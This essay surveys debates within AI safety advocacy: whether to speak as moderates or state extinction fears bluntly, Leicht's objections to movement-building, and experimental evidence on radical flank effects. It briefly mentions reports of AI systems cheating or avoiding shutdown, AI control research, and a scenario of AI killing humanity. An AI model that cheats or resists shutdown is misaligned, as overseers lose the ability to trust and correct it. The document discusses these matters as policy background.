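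The simplest answer to Shlegeris came from a commenter who distinguished moderate beliefs from a moderate strategy. The commenter held many political opinions far outside the mainstream but voted for whichever party seemed less bad at the time. Shlegeris added that his argument did not apply to 2020, because hardly anyone was then pressing AI companies to adopt particular safety practices. The forecasters had therefore not yet faced the kind of test he described.

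A harder objection to answer came from a commenter who noticed that nearly all the advantages on Shlegeris's list belong even more to physicists. People who choose easier questions get better feedback, whether or not those questions are the ones that matter, and asking what a company could do cheaply is easier than asking how to change the way the world governs AI. A defender of the post first denied that the two groups were asking different questions, then withdrew about half of that, but maintained that both need to know how fast AI will improve and why it is dangerous. Shlegeris has a good case on those shared questions, because people whose claims experts regularly attack should make fewer plain mistakes about AI. A PauseAI volunteer with a background in machine learning conceded that campaigners struggle to get real two-way conversations with company staff. Even with such conversations,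 campaigners could not learn from a company's engineers whether a treaty is feasible.

### Credibility

Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who writes about the politics of AI, made a more political case in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He argued that the technical argument that humans could lose control of AI is too complicated to rally a crowd, so organisers would have to draw on anger about jobs, the environment or big technology companies, and keep the message simple. The public and the press would then blame expert organisations for the movement's worst actions, because few people know the field well enough to tell its groups apart, opponents don't want to, and many of the groups share funders. He wrote that AI safety had already suffered from its association with Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive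 and donor later convicted of fraud.

After the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 69* (2026) quotes a conservative writer, Jordan Schachtel, who accused people worried about superintelligence of building a movement with an incentive to commit political violence. The suspect belonged to an online chat server run by PauseAI, which condemned the attack. According to Sun (2026) in *AI populism's warning shots*, most prominent people in AI safety also condemned it, but the reaction on Instagram was different. Many of those who cheered the suspect online saw the attack as class revenge and were not worried about extinction.

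It is harder to tell whether the blame did any damage. Aventine cites a review of 13 American polls published since September 2025, in which 80% of people supported government regulation of AI even if it slowed progress. Most of the polls probably came before the attack, so they are not conclusive.

Leicht instead proposed a collection of narrow groups, each speaking for one constituency. His model was Encode, a youth organisation that had worked on legislation against child sexual abuse material. A month later, TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (2025) reported that OpenAI had sent subpoenas to Encode and six other nonprofits. Encode had filed a brief supporting Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wanted to know who was funding the groups and whether they were coordinating. Encode faced the suspicion Leicht expected a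 movement to attract, despite its narrow focus.

Leicht also argued that a movement cannot revise its demands as the technology changes. Which policies are useful depends on shifting conditions, such as how good Chinese models are and how companies divide computing power between training and running models. A movement formed around a pause at GPT-4's level would have been out of date by 2025. A small group of experts can drop a demand quickly, but if a movement does so, thousands of supporters may feel betrayed. A road safety campaign can move from seatbelts to speed limits and still measure its progress by counting deaths, but nobody can measure a fall in extinction risk that way.

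This objection is convincing against demands that name a model or a number, but less so against demands that state a condition. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter mentioned GPT-4 and became dated, as Leicht would have predicted. The institute later called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, and new training methods do not make that demand obsolete. Leicht's example of a movement tied to a single goal was the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. One of his readers replied that much of that coalition had since regrouped around new goals, though the reader doubted that this produced good policy.

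Leicht also expected other causes to take over a safety movement. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, shared this fear and told Transformer that passionate people with a poor understanding of AI would overwhelm any alliance with broader anti-AI groups. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, thought technical people underestimate what the public can understand.

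In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the construction of data centers. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht treated the bill as an example of what he had feared. People who worry about jobs, the environment or extinction can all support a halt to construction, but only those worried about extinction care much about an international treaty. He argued that politicians would therefore pass the popular domestic part and postpone the rest, and that if the United States stopped alone, money, chips and researchers would move to countries where American voters had no influence.

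A critic answered in *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* that an anti-AI movement was forming whether Leicht liked it or not, and that safety advocates should try to steer it. Leicht agreed that the movement would form either way, but he worried that advocates had enough influence to damage their own position and too little to secure the precise policy they needed.

The evidence so far supports the critic slightly more than Leicht expected. A commenter on the exchange pointed out that the data center bill included a ban on exporting advanced AI chips to countries without laws against existential risks and other harms from AI. Leicht did not think this solved the problem of supply chains moving abroad, but a movement concerned only with jobs or electricity would be unlikely to have asked for it. By September Sanders was proposing to ban superintelligence, which is closer to what safety advocates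 want. Leicht conceded in *Seductive Salience* that the advocates had made a real contribution to Sanders's position, though he could not estimate its size. He doubted that it had made any useful law more likely.

Leicht also argued that paying for protests could weaken the support that already exists. In his view, legislators listen to a few thousand protesters because they take them as a sign of a much wider mood, and will discount the protest if they learn that somebody paid for it. He thought that apparently spontaneous opposition had helped defeat a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, and that it would have had less influence if safety groups had been seen organising it.

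Advocates have since given their opponents plenty of examples to cite. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to produce content about AI safety and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them. A fellowship for online creators required them to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. According to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, Public First Action, a safety group that wants AI companies to be more open, passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to political campaign funds. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI.

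The industry's allies also hide their donors. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* recounts how investigators exposed a news site that had a fake journalist and had accused safety advocates of extremism after the attack on Altman's home. The investigators suspected OpenAI of backing the site. PauseAI was one of the site's targets, so it is not a neutral source.

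The charge that safety groups manufactured the public mood is weak. The Seismic Foundation, which does marketing for AI safety, found that people ranked existential risk lowest among their concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. If safety groups had created the mood, the public would probably share more of their fears. Leicht thought the mood was genuine and worried about how it would look to officials. But he wrote in 2025 that senior officials were already dismissing advice they could trace to major safety funders, so a popular movement cannot have started this.

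One campaigner was furious that Leicht seemed to want a small group in San Francisco to decide who should hear about a danger to everyone's children. Leicht replied that he had nothing against the public taking part, but objected to organisations building a movement as a strategy. If people already cared, he thought, nobody needed to build one. His later position is harder to defend in this way, because *Seductive Salience* proposed keeping some safety questions out of public debate for a while so that officials could compromise. He admitted that the democratic objection troubled him.

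By August 2026 Leicht had an example of officials becoming worried without pressure from a public movement. He told ChinaTalk, in *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed the banks, which went to the Treasury, and that senior figures in the administration were now closely involved. This supports his view that safety policy does not need a mass movement. But it offers little evidence that advising officials from the inside works, because a frightening product seems to have persuaded people whom years of expert advice had not.

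Many in the field have chosen to put more effort into politics. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites a February 2026 survey in which AI safety leaders named advocacy, policy and governance as the top priority. That category includes quiet work with officials, so the result does not show that they favor protest. da Rui and Fournes of PauseAI go further and call movement-building badly neglected, because public pressure could make every other governance effort more likely to succeed.

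### Honest uncertainty

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, and a colleague tells reporters that everyone will almost certainly die. If the press treats the colleague as the voice of AI safety and the researcher stays silent, readers will assume that the researcher agrees. The researcher hasn't lied, but advocates who repeatedly let this happen are misreporting their own view. This argument assumes that advocates have a duty to tell the public what they believe and that people lump a field's members together, so it holds whether or not alarming messages are effective.

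A member of the field made an early version of this case on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023, when warnings about extinction were getting wide coverage. The writer thought that AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away, and perhaps more than twenty or thirty, but colleagues outside the field had the impression it was coming soon. The writer argued that if everyone was still alive in 2028, the warnings might look as silly as *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report on the exhaustion of natural resources, looks to people now. Leaders who had risked their reputations would be embarrassed, perhaps just as the real danger began. The writer advised advocates to say that nobody knew when such an AI would arrive, that it could well take more than a decade, and that work had to start now because it might come sooner and preparing would take a long time.

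Some readers answered that AI would keep doing impressive things, so people would not dismiss the warnings as baseless. The writer accepted this as a strong counterargument. But another reader expected that people who benefited from AI and saw no disaster would decide the danger had been imaginary.

Critics did eventually accuse pause advocates of raising a false alarm. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) observes that three years after the pause letter "humans are still around", and that most "doomers" have moved on to predicting mass unemployment. This is a poor argument, because the letter had not predicted human extinction by 2026. The earlier alarms had evidently not made the public ignore later ones, since Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026 reached far more people than Geoffrey Hinton's had when he left Google in 2023. Fortune (2026) attributes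 the difference to the public backlash against AI and data centers, which barely existed when Hinton spoke. But the 2023 writer was worried about a world in which AI advanced slowly, so that fear has not been fully tested.

Honesty about uncertainty also requires advocates to state their own estimate of the risk, but it does not require them to ask for smaller measures, as some moderates suppose it does. A commenter on Shlegeris's post imagined someone who is unsure, takes informed critics seriously, and still gives money to PauseAI or joins its protests. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and tells the public only that disaster is "unlikely" is misleading people too, since most would regard a one in ten chance of everyone dying as an emergency.

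The YouTube presenter Hank Green brought an alarming message about AI to his audience without pretending that it was his own opinion. ControlAI sponsored an episode of his science channel, and he then told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he takes many views of AI seriously but leans towards thinking it silly to believe that AI would kill us.

### Friendliness with the companies

All three arguments are weaker if moderates cannot judge the companies accurately. One commenter on Shlegeris's post argued that the better people know and like someone, the harder they find it to believe that person is doing harm. The commenter thought this was the main cause of regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve the industry they oversee. Another commenter pointed out that a moderate's feedback comes from reality "as interpreted by people at AI companies". Over time, moderates may adopt assumptions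 that company staff never question and accept limits that staff regard as fixed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety risk becoming "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt those companies much.

Shlegeris had conceded the general point at the start, but he replied that working from outside avoids much of the danger and that knowing the companies had not made him think well of them. He said they were full of intelligent and often well-meaning people who were nonetheless heading thoughtlessly towards destroying the world, out of ignorance, greed and personal ambition. He thought his anger was better informed than the radicals'. Another participant added that moderates deal mostly with safety researchers, who are generally not doing anything bad, though their employers may have influenced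 them. The commenter who had raised the problem agreed that this reduced it.

When someone asked Shlegeris whether he had persuaded the companies of anything, he pointed to their research on AI control, the kind of damage-limiting safeguard that Redwood works on, and gave Google DeepMind's safety plan as an example. A sceptic thought the idea was so obvious that companies would have pursued it anyway. Shlegeris replied that working out the details and pressing for them had made a big difference to the companies' plans.

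Shlegeris also agreed that moderates have relationships to protect and cannot criticise companies as freely in public. This did not trouble him much, because he says harsher things in private, sometimes to quite large groups. One commenter thought this had a disadvantage, because people who disagree cannot challenge remarks they never hear. Speaking candidly in private may help Shlegeris keep his own thinking clear, but it doesn't help voters or legislators who hear only his public remarks.

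## The case for stating the most alarming view plainly

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks advocates do harm when they share their real fears only in private. He published *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* in the summer of 2025, before his book with Yudkowsky came out. He urged people, especially those working in AI policy, to say what they believe about the danger "loudly and often". He thought many of his friends in Washington were being cowardly and that their caution had probably already done damage.

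### What Soares means by courage

Soares uses "courage" to mean saying plainly what you think the main danger is. He distinguishes this from rudeness, and accepts that arrogance annoys people and can cause a backlash. A courageous advocate can tell a senator what they believe, acknowledge that the senator need not agree, offer to explain their reasons, and suggest working together in the meantime wherever their interests overlap.

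Soares gave examples of courageous statements in the discussion beneath *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* on LessWrong. One is calling the race to superintelligence ridiculously risky and saying humanity should not be running it. Another is telling a listener that "this is your most likely cause of death". A third is an AI developer saying that ideally every AI company would shut down, but that he is building superintelligence anyway because he expects to do it better than the next person. Soares considers the developer's behaviour a bit cowardly but the statement courageous, provided the developer means it.

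His evasive examples sound more reasonable. One speaker, whose real fear is superintelligence, says everyone can agree that it would be bad if AI helped terrorists make bioweapons. Two others believe the danger is substantial, but one tells people to worry "even if you think the chance of it happening is very small" and the other talks about companies managing "tail risks". Someone with different beliefs could say any of these things honestly, so people can apply this standard to themselves much more easily than to each other.

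Soares's test is whether a speaker has named the key issue and conveyed how dire they think it is, which doesn't require frightening the listener as much as possible. Some people give a low probability of disaster only because they expect humanity to change course. Soares thinks they should still say that the present course leads to disaster.

One reader, who did not believe the claim in the book's title but agreed about honesty, gave a real example. *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario in which AI kills nearly everyone with a bioweapon and hunts down the survivors with drones. When its writers discuss it, they often use much milder phrases, such as saying that AI "could move against humans".

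### Why a softer message might fail

Soares believes that listeners take their cue from a speaker's embarrassment. One reader agreed, having found that talking about AI in an ashamed way sounded like showing off rather than concern. Soares also thinks advocates forget how much support they have. He suggests asking dismissive people what they know that the Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and most-cited researchers do not. This works well for arguing that the danger is serious but badly for arguing that extinction is nearly certain, since most of those experts give much lower odds.

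Soares also thinks that a small request makes the claim of a huge danger look suspicious. He expects listeners to find it "fishy" that people who believe everyone is going to die would ask companies for annual reports, and to look for another motive, such as protecting established companies from competitors. He was thinking of SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor vetoed, though a friend who had helped write the bill thought it failed because it asked for slightly too much. The suspicion is not always fair, since someone who asks for warning labels on cigarettes may well believe that smoking kills. But people usually understand that a warning label is a first step, and an advocate who never mentions extinction cannot explain what the annual report is a first step towards.

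Soares's favourite story is about a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iran produce nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe everyone out, perhaps starting in as little as three years. Soares says the guests were surprised, and that they spoke more plainly at later meetings, with good results as far as he could tell.

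The story involves one unnamed official who had agreed to have dinner with people worried about AI. Some of Soares's acquaintances suspect that politicians tell such people what they want to hear, and he cannot reveal enough about his meetings to settle the matter. Another participant in the discussion thought the story showed which beliefs officials accept but little about how to express them. Still, the guests had evidently misjudged the official. Soares suspects this happens often, because people mistake their own discomfort at saying something unusual for evidence that it would go badly.

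Softening the message can also cause problems later, because an official who has heard only about bioweapons one year may lose patience on hearing the next year that everyone is likely to die. Soares also worries that advocates who talk only about lesser dangers may discourage a legislator who was just beginning to think about the greater one.

A campaigner who had spent about a year at PauseAI described trying the softer approach of recruiting people through other grievances about AI. The campaigner had expected these recruits to come round to the extinction risk, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. PauseAI persuaded the organisers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, to share its material, but got no response. Campaigns about copyright also attracted little attention. The campaigner now wants all campaigning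 to lead with extinction. When PauseAI protested that Google DeepMind had broken its safety commitments, for example, the signs and speeches gave extinction as a main reason to care.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, argues that campaigners who want ordinary people to vote, organise and write letters have to start with what those people already care about, not with extinction. But it credits ControlAI's three-person team with using the extinction message to win public backing for AI safety measures from more than a hundred parliamentarians. If both accounts are right, policymakers need a softened message less than the public does, yet advocates in Washington have been softening it for them.

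### What the book endorsements show

Soares's main evidence was the advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book is as blunt as its title, and he had expected a much less favorable response. He was open about whom he and Yudkowsky had approached.

| Group | Response |
|---|---|
| Famous strangers, such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey | Few answered |
| Media personalities | A number said they don't really endorse books, and many of those offered an interview instead |
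| People working in AI | Most declined to comment |
| Elected officials | Most declined to comment, though some praised the book privately |
| National security professionals | Of about seven, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time |
| Prominent people reached through distant personal connections | Nearly all thought the subject important, and most gave a solid endorsement |

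The last group included the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church and the actor Stephen Fry. Soares could not remember any such approach failing. But the list he was keeping "quickly devolved into chaos", so he thought he had probably forgotten a few, and we can't calculate a success rate from his account.

The national security figure is more precise, but it covers only seven people. Five out of seven would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 96% even if Soares had picked them at random, which he did not. He does not explain how he chose them. People who work in AI are best placed to check the technical argument, and they mostly said nothing. Someone can also praise a book without believing its title. And nobody sent the same people a milder book, so the endorsements cannot show that bluntness helped.

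The endorsements are better evidence against the specific prediction that respectable people would refuse to attach their names to something so extreme. One of the book's authors argued, fairly, that the praise would have been surprising even if it had been cherry-picked as selectively as possible, because "you usually just can't find cherries like those". The friend who had worked on SB 1047 admitted that the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of what people in Washington would accept, but pointed out that what worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

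One participant thought opinion in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares disagreed, saying that congressional staff had been receptive when he began meeting them in the summer of 2023. Their reaction was a large part of why he proposed the book to Yudkowsky. He thought that stories of AI systems cheating or avoiding shutdown had mattered at least as much as new abilities, and that Congress had heard them because blunt people had gone there to tell them. The endorsements came after all of this, so they aren't evidence for one explanation over the other.

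When Soares wrote, none of the members of Congress who had privately praised the book would do so in public. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) reported in a first-anniversary post that the book had become an instant bestseller, that its admirers ranged from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon, and that Representative Brad Sherman had held it up in Congress in January 2026.

### What the moderates replied

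Shlegeris agreed that people should not seem ashamed of what they say. But he finds it annoying when someone treats a contentious claim as obvious to him, and he thinks other listeners do too. They wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or takes them for an idiot. It also becomes harder for them to say that the claim isn't obvious to them and ask for the reasons. Shlegeris prefers to state his concerns plainly while signalling which are easier to accept. For example, he thinks it is easier to persuade someone that AI is a huge deal than that an AI might want to take our things. He admitted that he had once annoyed someone this way in a talk, and he warned readers that not everyone admires his social skills or Soares's.

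Soares replied that he did not want anyone to condescend or to pretend that something was obvious. He was worried about advocates who spend so much time arguing over whether the risk is 25% or 90% that they sound unsure of everything. When an official asks how bad things look, they convey only their doubts, even though people on both sides of that argument think the companies are being reckless. Shlegeris doubted that this was common, because he could not think of anyone who had been too timid to state their convictions to officials for that reason.

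Another commenter, who disagreed with Soares about a great deal, pointed out that people can confidently say there is a realistic way for AI to cause an existential catastrophe, and that society should do much more about it, without claiming that everyone will die. The commenter thought people should work out which position they can defend with courage and then present it as sensible. Moderates can therefore follow most of Soares's advice, though the commenter warned that he did not mean retreating to whatever claim is hardest to attack.

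A commenter speaking from what they called the 25% perspective raised a harder objection. They could not honestly announce that AI development "is ridiculous and should stop", because a coalition formed to stop it might make many possible futures much worse. The commenter compared such a coalition to the Iranian leftists who said the Shah's regime had to end. The leftists were right in a sense, but much depended on how the regime ended.

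Someone answered that many people in the field privately wish AI development would stop, but fear that a badly designed halt would do harm. They tell outsiders that stopping is naive and that they prefer to continue with safeguards, so outsiders never learn about the wish. The commenter agreed, admitted making the same mistake, and promised to say more consistently that "obviously I wish people just wouldn't do this", a view someone can hold while opposing every proposed pause.

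A few readers thought Soares did not go far enough. One wanted advocates to call people who build advanced AI evil and ostracise them until they resigned. This reader argued that nobody believes in a threat to their children if the people warning them won't condemn those responsible. The LessWrong user TsviBT replied that someone can do evil without being evil, and that calling them evil makes it harder for them to change gradually. Soares's definition of courage is about naming the danger and does not require such condemnation.

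### How MIRI puts this into practice

MIRI's publications follow Soares's advice. In *The Problem* (2025), Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues say they expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. They quote the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement but also call for a "sufficiently aggressive policy response", which the statement's signatories had not done.

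They also quote two remarks by Geoffrey Hinton. In one, he says that if he were advising governments, he would give a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. In the other, from April 2024, he says he actually thinks the existential threat is above 50%. The remarks may not cover the same period, and an expert can reasonably lower a personal estimate because colleagues are less worried. Still, an official who heard only the first remark would not know how worried Hinton was.

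In November 2026 MIRI began an advertising campaign, with plans for cinemas and outdoor sites in New York. Its message was that the public had never agreed to the risks of superintelligence and could refuse them. In *rcc's Shortform*, the LessWrong user rcc (2026) approved of the effort but doubted it would persuade newcomers. The video does not define superintelligence or explain why it would threaten anyone, so viewers mainly learn that extinction would be bad, which they already knew. Another user thought the video was fine because plenty of people already distrust AI companies. The campaign easily passes Soares's test of courage, but rcc thought viewers also needed a reason to believe its claim.

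### Grace's disagreements with her colleagues

Katja Grace, who has run large surveys of AI researchers, wants the public to understand the harm unchecked AI development could cause. Her *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) is a quick list of points on which people around her seemed to see things very differently from her.

Grace thinks it is far more important to stop dangerous AI soon than to avoid stopping too much. She says sophisticated people worry about overregulation and about getting every rule exactly right, but she considers the stakes of regulating too much tiny compared with those of regulating too little. She also expects that badly designed rules will very often just slow things down. The commenter who mentioned Iran would object to that last point. Her comparison is strong if a clumsy rule only causes delay, but a rule that drives development to a less careful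 country, as Leicht fears, could increase the danger it was supposed to reduce.

Grace also doubts that a halt would last extremely long. She compares people who worry about this to a person on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they never get warm again. She reasons that if AI is so valuable, people are unlikely to forget about it. She finds the opposing view so strange that she wonders whether she is missing something.

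Grace does not think involving the public is very dangerous either. Some of her colleagues, she writes, treat the public like a "wild and crazy god" that might do anything once awake. The attitude has a long history. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the field deliberately excluded the public for years and relied on researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach directly. By the time Grace wrote, a popular movement was forming anyway, so keeping quiet protected less than it once had.

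### Silence as a kind of distancing

Soares criticises people who privately agree with Yudkowsky but keep quiet or talk about something safer. He doesn't object to people who think Yudkowsky is wrong and say so, as long as they also say what they do believe. Officials and journalists judge how common a belief is partly by who states it. If ten people hold a view and only two admit it, the view looks eccentric, and the other eight have more reason to stay silent. Soares thinks many advocates in Washington have put themselves in this position by treating the opinions of sceptics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun as the scientific consensus and presenting their own as a fringe view. He believes that most experts' views are closer to those of the advocates.

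On this account, someone who privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% but publicly says "I'm not a doomer" does more harm than someone who says nothing. Listeners are likely to conclude that the speaker isn't very worried, even though the remark may be accurate if "doomer" means someone who is nearly certain of catastrophe.

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic showed how quickly this kind of silence can end. He said publicly that almost everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic believed there was a decent chance that AI could kill us all. In *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, Merchant (2026) reports that safety researchers still at both companies then confirmed that they were worried too. Merchant, a technology critic who does not believe AI will exterminate humanity, spent that week answering questions from people who seldom talk about AI. The researchers had presumably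 been worried before Coxon resigned, but found it easier to say so after he had spoken.

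## The case for letting extreme and moderate groups work separately

Soares wants other advocates to speak more bluntly, and Leicht wants them to stop building a movement. Some people in the field think neither should have much say in what the other does. They think AI safety has room for both extreme and moderate groups, which can disagree in public without trying to silence each other.

### No veto over other advocates

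The clearest statement of this position is a 2025 comment under *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, the LessWrong post in which Hendrycks introduced his paper on sabotaging rival AI projects. It came from the user who had once feared that Yudkowsky's TIME article would make the whole field look bad.

This user thought Yudkowsky was too confident of doom. They also thought someone with his views would do better to test AI systems for dangerous abilities, use the results to convince technical experts, and then take the experts' agreement to governments. But the user had come to think it was fine that he published the article, and wished the field had welcomed such a variety of approaches earlier.

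The user thought none of the groups needed "a veto over each other", since they no longer shared a single reputation. The user thought effective altruism had gone wrong by treating its reputation as common property, because then anything one member says can hurt all the others and give them grounds to complain. A group with its own reputation mostly harms only itself when it does something embarrassing.

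The case for working separately depends on how outsiders behave, and separation may not protect groups that share a funder. Open Philanthropy funded so many groups that damage to one could spread through it to the rest. A large funder also has something close to a veto over the groups it supports, because it can end their grants.

Disapproval from colleagues is a much weaker veto, and it works mainly on people who are already cautious. It did not stop Yudkowsky from publishing in TIME, though it apparently kept some policy staff from mentioning military force. A field that relies on disapproval to protect its shared reputation may lose its more careful speakers while those who embarrass it continue to speak.

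### How a radical group could help a moderate one

The no-veto position requires only that the groups do each other little harm. Some advocates also hope that the extreme groups will increase support for the moderate ones. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect, a term that also covers cases where extreme groups reduce support for moderate ones. Herbert Haines coined the term while studying the American civil rights movement. His *Radical Flank Effects* classes groups as radical or moderate by how legitimate outsiders consider their aims, language and tactics.

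The best-known way an extreme group can help a moderate one is by contrast. Someone who has heard only of a group that wants mandatory safety tests for AI may think that group extreme. After hearing of another group that wants to shut down every large data center, the same person may find the tests modest.

A radical group can also draw attention that moderates then use. Insulate Britain blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked its tactics, and the group said its direct action had failed. But Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that more moderate groups working on insulation then gained ground and won real policy changes. In its research, Social Change Lab credits the protests with greatly raising the issue's profile. But gas prices were also climbing steeply when the protests began in September 2021, which gave people another reason to think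 about insulation.

Extreme groups can also help moderates bargain, because a company facing people who want to close it has a reason to make a deal with people who want less. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter wanted more "bad cop" groups to make AI companies act on their stated intentions. An animal welfare researcher who had joined AI protests doubted that more radical tactics would help while companies and governments were saying they intended to regulate.

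Something similar may have happened with donors to the civil rights movement. Waging Nonviolence (2022) describes Haines's study of donations to seven major civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. According to Social Change Lab, Haines found that white donors responded to more radical black organisations by giving more to moderate ones such as the NAACP. Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference was among the radical groups in this comparison, so how radical a group seems can change a good deal in hindsight.

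Radical groups can also hurt moderate ones. If people see the groups as one movement, they may blame the moderates for what the radicals do. Rogers thought this most likely when somebody turns to violence, because the whole movement then "feels tarnished". A government may also respond by restricting protest for everyone.

### What the experiments found

Donation records cannot easily show whether a group's radical tactics came before or after a moderate rival's success. The group may have turned to those tactics because the rival was already winning money and attention. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) avoided this problem by using two online experiments. Participants read about one campaign group and then about a moderate one, whose description was the same for everyone. The researchers varied the first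 group's demands and tactics independently.

The animal rights experiment had 1,116 participants. The other group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or an end to all human use of animals. Its activists either marched peacefully and held teach-ins, or blocked traffic, poured blood and entrails over streets and meat trucks, and in some cases advocated violence.

In the climate experiment, which had 1,656 participants, the other group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its activists either marched, or damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

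Average support for the moderate group was as follows:

| What participants read about the other group | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate demands, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.44 |
| Radical demands, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.19 |
| Moderate demands, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.52 |
| Radical demands, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.80 |

Across both kinds of demand, radical tactics raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate experiment. Each increase is about a seventh of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary. If you picked one person at random from those who read about radical tactics and one from those who read about peaceful tactics, the first would be more supportive about 54% of the time.

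Participants also considered the moderate group less radical and identified with it more, as the contrast explanation predicts. In the climate experiment, they were slightly more willing to attend the group's events or sign its petitions. The effect did not differ between Republicans and Democrats. The radical groups lost support.

Simpson and colleagues acknowledged that their design made people more likely to contrast the two groups, because they read about both within minutes. After a longer gap, people might have remembered that animal rights activists throw entrails but not which group did it.

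*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) looked for the effect in a real campaign. For a week in November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists blocked the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing the gantries above it. The polling company YouGov surveyed people just before and just after the protests, and 1,415 answered both times. Average support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group, rose from 4.35 to 4.41, and average identification with it rose from 3.98 to 4.06. Both tended to rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil.

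The protests probably caused only part of these small increases. In Social Change Lab's figures, each extra point of awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth, and average awareness rose by 0.21 points. Even if greater awareness caused the extra support, it would explain only about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in support.

The UN climate summit COP27 took place at the same time and may explain some of the rest. Social Change Lab replied that news of the summit should have increased support for climate policies too. That support did rise, but no more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil than among others. This pattern is a good reason to think the link with Friends of the Earth is real, but it is discouraging for anyone who cares more about policy than about support for Friends of the Earth. There were also weak signs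 of polarisation, with people who already disliked climate groups becoming slightly less supportive of climate policies.

Campaigners have made the result sound larger. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) cites a rise in support for Friends of the Earth from 50.4% to 53.7%, or about two million more people. In Social Change Lab's own account, those figures are for support for the group's goals, while support for the group itself rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The fund isn't a neutral source, because it pays for disruptive climate protest.

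Brent Simpson worked on both the 2022 experiments and the Just Stop Oil paper, but other researchers have had less success. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, gave people invented newspaper articles about protest groups. In a British experiment with 485 participants, the presence of a violent group increased support for the peaceful one. In an American experiment with 455, the main result was lower support for the violent group.

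The largest test, reported in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, was an experiment on 8,001 French adults, more than in all the studies above combined. Reading about extreme protests did not make people more supportive of a moderate climate group. It made them less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of measures such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. These drops were larger when the protests were more extreme.

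Two of the researchers behind the 2022 experiments had found similar harm earlier. In *The activist's dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff reported that extreme protests reduced support for the movements using them in all six of their experiments, and for the underlying cause in five. But Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two smaller studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, in which people turned against the disruptive activists but not the wider climate movement.

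According to Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, Chamberlain and Madsen (2025) found in their review that radicals can help or harm moderates, and thought harm more likely when radicals use violence. So any benefit to moderates is small, while the radicals themselves nearly always lose support. Someone who joins a disruptive group mainly to make moderates look good can be fairly certain that their own group will lose support, but not that moderates will benefit.

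### Extreme demands without extreme tactics

All of these results are about extreme tactics, which AI radicals mostly don't use, though Stop AI is a partial exception. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, Shlegeris counted PauseAI and MIRI as radicals because of their demands. The animal welfare researcher on the Effective Altruism Forum called PauseAI moderate in its tactics, though not in its demands.

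The most relevant comparison in the 2022 experiments is therefore between groups that both marched peacefully, one with modest demands and the other with radical ones. Support for the moderate group was slightly higher after people had read the radical demands, by 0.22 points out of 7 and 1.75 out of 100. These differences could easily be chance, and neither experiment showed a reliable effect of demands on support. A lawful campaign for an international ban may do little to make Redwood Research or the Center for AI Safety more popular, but the experiments give no sign that it would make them less popular, which is all the no-veto position needs.

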